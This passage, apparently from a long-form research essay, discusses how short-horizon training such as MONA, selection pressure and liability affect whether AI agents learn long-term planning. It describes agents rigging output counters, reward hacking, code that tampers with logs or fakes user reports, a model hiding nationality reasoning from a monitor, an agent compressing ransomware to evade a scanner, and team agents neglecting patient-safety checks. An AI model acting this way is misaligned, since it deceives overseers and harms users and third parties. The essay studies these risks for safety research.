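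The ten workshops show what the method gives up. Suppose the agents move to a different workshop after every episode, so each agent visits each workshop once:

| Agent | Record if it stays | Record if it rotates |
|---|---|---|
| Rigs the counter in the first episode | 180 | 95 |
| Builds the tool in the first episode | 135 | 100 |
| Always produces | 100 | 115 |

The rotating rigger gets 0 in its first episode, 15 in the workshop with the tool and 10 in each of the other eight. The producers do best because they visit both altered workshops without losing reward to make either change. Rotation thus stops the owner from selecting either the rigger or the builder, so it restores both the safety of a short horizon and its loss of performance.

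Rotation did not work in the news simulation. The copies of the audience drifted apart, so the right behavior in one could be wrong in another. Rotation made learning harder when there was no outer loop, and it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when there was one. Long projects probably differ from one another even more than these audiences did, and a newcomer to a project lacks the tacit context that makes such work hard to divide.

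### Selection among language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a selection experiment with language-model agents. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

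The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalized errors and fell to 10% in the market that charged for output. In the market that charged for output, an agent writing the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units per round and went bankrupt within five rounds, so the survivors had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, so accuracy fell even though nobody had set out to reward wrong answers.

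In a third version, the program removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be due to chance, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the collapse. Selection can evidently change a group of language-model agents without giving any of them a motive. But the experiment doesn't test for far-sighted behavior, because an answer in one round had no effect on the problems in the next. A closer test would combine this market with something like the prisoner's dilemma, so that an agent could lose money now to earn more later.

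Selecting by score doesn't always favour cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a series of agents that improved through rewrites of their own supporting software, with versions kept or discarded based on a numeric grade. The researchers then tested the agents on a different kind of task, speeding up small programs, using 38 test cases. Later agents in the series reward hacked less often, although the grade had never measured reward hacking. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

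### A check for returning credit

Developers can use the same test for all these routes by changing what an action does to later episodes, keeping everything in the current episode the same, and seeing what else changes.

The easier half of the check concerns the training signal. Developers take a recorded action, alter its later results, and recalculate every number that decides whether the behavior survives. In the workshop, they could compare a rigged counter that stays rigged with one that silently resets overnight:

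| What decides whether rigging survives | Counter stays rigged | Counter resets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the current episode | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's forecast of total real output | 90 | 90 |
| Planner's reward, or a joint reward, from the final count | 180 | 90 |
| Note-writer's reward from the next episode's count | 20 | 10 |
| Record used to choose between agents after ten episodes | 180 | 90 |

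If the number changes, credit is crossing the episode boundary. The owner must not know about the reset, because learning of it would be a legitimate reason to change the forecast. The check leaves notes and tools in place, so it does not treat the information they carry as a fault. But it has to cover every process that decides which agents survive, including customers cancelling their subscriptions, which a developer who examines only the training code will miss.

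A clean signal does not prove that the agent is short-sighted, because a model may have learned to plan ahead elsewhere and still do so. The other half of the check therefore tests the agent's choices. Developers tell the agent in one simulation that the counter will stay rigged, and in another that it will reset. A one-episode optimizer produces in both instead of rigging the counter. An agent that rigs the counter only when the change will last is acting for later episodes. The nationality test in *MONA* works on the same principle. It changed one fact in each application and kept the rest, and the correct answer, the same. The ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply.

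*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) comes close to this check in a game where language-model agents decide whether to help one another when helping lowers their own payoff. The researchers told the agents a discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99, and most of the models cooperated more when the factor was higher, meaning that the future counted for more. A language model's horizon therefore depends partly on what it reads. One sentence in a session's notes, such as an instruction to maximize the count over the whole project, might lengthen that horizon without any change in training. The choice half of the check could detect this, though the signal half would not.

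### Failures that need no foresight

A composition can pass both halves of the check and still do harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

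Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6, and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The transcripts suggest a cause unrelated to later rewards, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it and sometimes treated it as someone else's job. Across the models, these behaviors accounted for about 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. There, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents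 were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Shortening the agents' horizons would not have helped, because each was already attending only to its own part of the work. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably fixed the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The safety lead doesn't need a long horizon, because it can run the complete program, look for missed patients and fix the fault within one episode, and an overseer can reward it the same day.

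## Whether developers would accept the cost

Suppose the workshop owner keeps the one-episode agent, which makes 100 units and does not tamper with the counter. A competitor uses a far-sighted agent that makes 135 units and has not rigged anything so far. Even if the owner's choice is wise, the competitor's higher output may put the workshop out of business.

Whether developers would accept a loss of capability depends partly on whether it leaves them a fixed percentage behind competitors or slows their growth. A workshop that makes 26% less than its competitor can survive if customers have another reason to prefer it. Slower growth is harder to survive, because a firm that grows by 30% a year for ten years ends up more than twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 20% a year.

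### What customers pay for

Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI systems for long-term goals, because people have such goals themselves. A company's owner, for example, wants it to be as profitable as possible a year from now. But he adds that nobody is asking for an AI that cares about the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion. Episodes of about a year might therefore satisfy most customers, but they would also give an agent plenty of time to benefit from gaining money or influence, or from tampering with the measure of its performance.

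Some AI products already act on their own initiative over long periods. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), the agents can browse the web proactively, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. These abilities aren't evidence of how OpenAI trained the agents, since each email or purchase could have been a separate episode.

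Companies publish little about how long their training tasks are. *MONA* noted in 2025 that developers were increasingly using reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Moonshot is unusual in having disclosed that it trained Kimi's orchestrator this way. Training tasks are probably getting longer, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the reward depends on the final result.

AI safety research may be an exception to the commercial pressure. Carlsmith thinks that much of it consists of short tasks that people can check, and he expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short in calendar time. People could use their own judgment to guard against more distant harms. A developer that uses AI for its own safety research is both the customer and one of the parties at risk, so it has more reason than most buyers to accept a somewhat weaker system. Even so, Carlsmith thinks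 people may well train AIs with long-term goals.

### DeepMind's advice to wait

Even MONA's inventors do not recommend it for current systems. They thought the agents of early 2025 were too weak, and used for tasks with too little at stake, to justify the likely loss of performance. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, and to correct the reward whenever they catch an agent exploiting it.

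They expect this to stop working as agents improve. In their example, an agent learns to make money by using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A basic scanner of outgoing code catches the ransomware. But if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a training signal, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because compressing the code would not make its actions look more useful to the overseer.

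The researchers think MONA may become necessary, though not sufficient, once developers can't detect or correct important kinds of reward hacking. For example, an agent might be running in too many places to patch, or actively prevent the patch. They would also consider using MONA earlier if developers cared a great deal about some safety property, could not tolerate even rare disguised failures, and did not trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive.

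This advice is now harder to apply. Agents that can finish a week's work are not weak in the way the 2025 agents were, though developers may still be able to find and fix most of their failures. A developer who waits for clear evidence may also switch too late, because the main reason to switch is that reward hacking has begun to escape detection, which the developer's monitoring will not reveal.

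One piece of the advice does apply to current systems. Ordinary training taught a model to hide nationality in its loan summaries, so the researchers advise developers who include a monitor in the reward not to train over the full horizon unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. Following this advice would shorten the horizon only where a monitor is part of the reward, so it might reduce capability much less than using MONA everywhere.

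### A human chief executive with AI engineers

Developers would feel less pressure to abandon bounded designs if long-term planning gave AI little advantage. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this is likely. They call a goal short-term if people can judge its result on its own merits. Examples include designing a bridge, writing software, choosing a mix of stocks to hold for a week and winning a game of chess. A long-term goal might be to develop a strategy that maximizes a company's value over the next decade.

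Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The first firm should be at a severe disadvantage if far-sighted AI is as valuable as many people fear, but Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the future is hard to predict. Complex weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Companies and countries depend on large numbers of people who are also hard to predict, so Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns there too. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above average and earned three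 times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

People can also evaluate an AI adviser more easily than an AI chief executive. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a board can understand that plan and measure its results. An AI chief executive's strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that can only be explained by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman don't expect sensible boards to do that.

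Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, agreed in his reply that AI will probably be at its best on short, well-defined decisions. He thought deliberately focusing on such work could significantly postpone the most serious dangers, though not indefinitely. But he called the evidence about executives the weakest part of the essay. Successful executives are quite intelligent, they also rely on long experience, and companies choose them imperfectly. Their high pay, if anything, suggests that their ability has a large effect on results. A reader of the essay objected more simply that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that beats human planning.

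The argument from prediction also leaves out patience. The one-episode optimizer in the workshop loses 35 units because it will not give up 10 units today for 5 more in each later episode, not because it forecasts badly. Seeing the benefit of that trade takes no special foresight, just as a person can save for retirement without being able to predict the economy. Long-range investment may therefore remain worthwhile even if long-range forecasting brings diminishing returns.

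Barak and Edelman can reply that the human chief executive pursues the long-term goals while the AI does the work. This is a good reply, but like Drexler's case, it requires that people with AI advice can recognize most of the investments worth making. It also covers only firms that keep a person in charge of strategy, and a competitor might find a person too slow for that role.

### Late complaints and longer horizons

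Christiano's main disagreement was that a company could end up with a far-sighted AI even if it only wanted short tasks done well.

Suppose an AI writes code for a company. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain it, or by running it and measuring what happens in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, especially when the AI is a better programmer than its reviewers, so competition favours companies that do this. But training then rewards any code that makes the first hour look good, including code that tampers with logs or fakes user reports.

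Weeks later, the company talks to some users and discovers the tampering. The obvious remedy is to label those cases as failures and train on them. The AI might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds that the company would eventually discover. In the second case, an AI that optimized for results within one hour now optimizes for results over the following weeks. Repeating the remedy after each late discovery can lengthen that horizon again. Christiano's rough guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

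A company could keep the horizon short by using problems it discovers late to improve its reviewers' checks, without changing the scores of the code that caused them. This would probably be slower, since the reviewers would have to work out what they had missed. Christiano expected that without an easy technical solution, many developers would take the faster route and tell themselves that someone else would if they didn't.

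### Who pays for the harm

One participant in the exchange doubted companies would be so careless, arguing that using an AI that deceives its owner is like employing a dishonest accountant, which companies already pay to avoid. Another expected society to bear most of the harm, as with carbon emissions, and thought companies would settle for making the visible problems go away.

In an invented example, a far-sighted agent earns its company $135,000 a year and a bounded one earns $100,000. Each year, the far-sighted agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 million of harm to other people, an expected cost of $50,000, while the bounded agent causes no such harm.

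| Rule | Far-sighted agent's expected value to the company | Agent the company prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays nothing for the harm | $135,000 | Far-sighted |
| The company pays for all of it | $85,000 | Bounded |
| Courts trace the harm to the company half the time | $110,000 | Far-sighted |
| The company can pay at most $20 million | $115,000 | Far-sighted |

The bounded agent is better for society as a whole because it gives up $35,000 to avoid an expected $50,000 of harm. But the company will choose it only if it expects to pay for more than 70% of that harm. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in the last row by making the company pay for the risk every year. For a harm that no insurer could cover, such as a permanent loss of human control, liability would do little, and a government would have to restrict the agent in advance.

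Some buyers would prefer a bounded agent even without legal pressure. A bank that would lose its own money to a dishonest trading agent already has the incentives described in the second row. A short horizon can also leave the buyer no worse off. In *MONA*'s programming experiment, the short-horizon agent wrote better programs, so a customer who could measure the real quality of the code would have chosen it. Buyers are most likely to reject bounded designs when the far-sighted agent is more productive and other people bear the harm.

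### Restraint as a rule

Microsoft has begun to commit itself to restraint voluntarily. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the head of Microsoft AI, sets out a plan for very capable AI that mostly works in particular domains, with real limits on its autonomy. Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Diagnosis is a bounded task with a checkable answer, so a system like this could be very valuable without a long horizon. But the comparison with doctors does not measure how much capability the limits take away, which would require a comparison with a less restricted system. Suleyman acknowledges a "collective action problem", because less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely.

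In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

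A model could plan years ahead and still obey this rule. The capability it loses depends on how often the rules block the only way forward. If that happened at 0.5% of steps and nobody could grant an exception, a model would fail about 5% of ten-step tasks and 39% of hundred-step tasks for this reason alone. If a person could quickly approve a permitted alternative, most of these failures would become delays. Neither Microsoft nor anyone else seems to have published a measurement, and there may be nothing to measure so far because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

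Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a much stricter rule, under which governments would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. They don't think safety tests can replace a ban, because a capable enough agent could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. An agent like BoMAI, which Michael Cohen also designed, would presumably remain legal because it plans only to the end of its episode.

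Under a ban, society would lose whatever only the forbidden agents could do. Nobody has measured this loss either, and it could be very large in work where investments compound. But every developer under the same law would give up the same agents, so the workshop owner could keep the one-episode agent without losing customers to the competitor next door. The owner might still lose customers to a competitor in a country without the ban.

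Regulators would also have to decide what counts as long-term planning. How far ahead an agent plans is much harder to establish than how many chips a company has, and the company's training code may not be enough to tell. A company can also get long-term planners by selecting agents for their results over a year, so the law would have to cover how companies choose between agents as well as how they train them.
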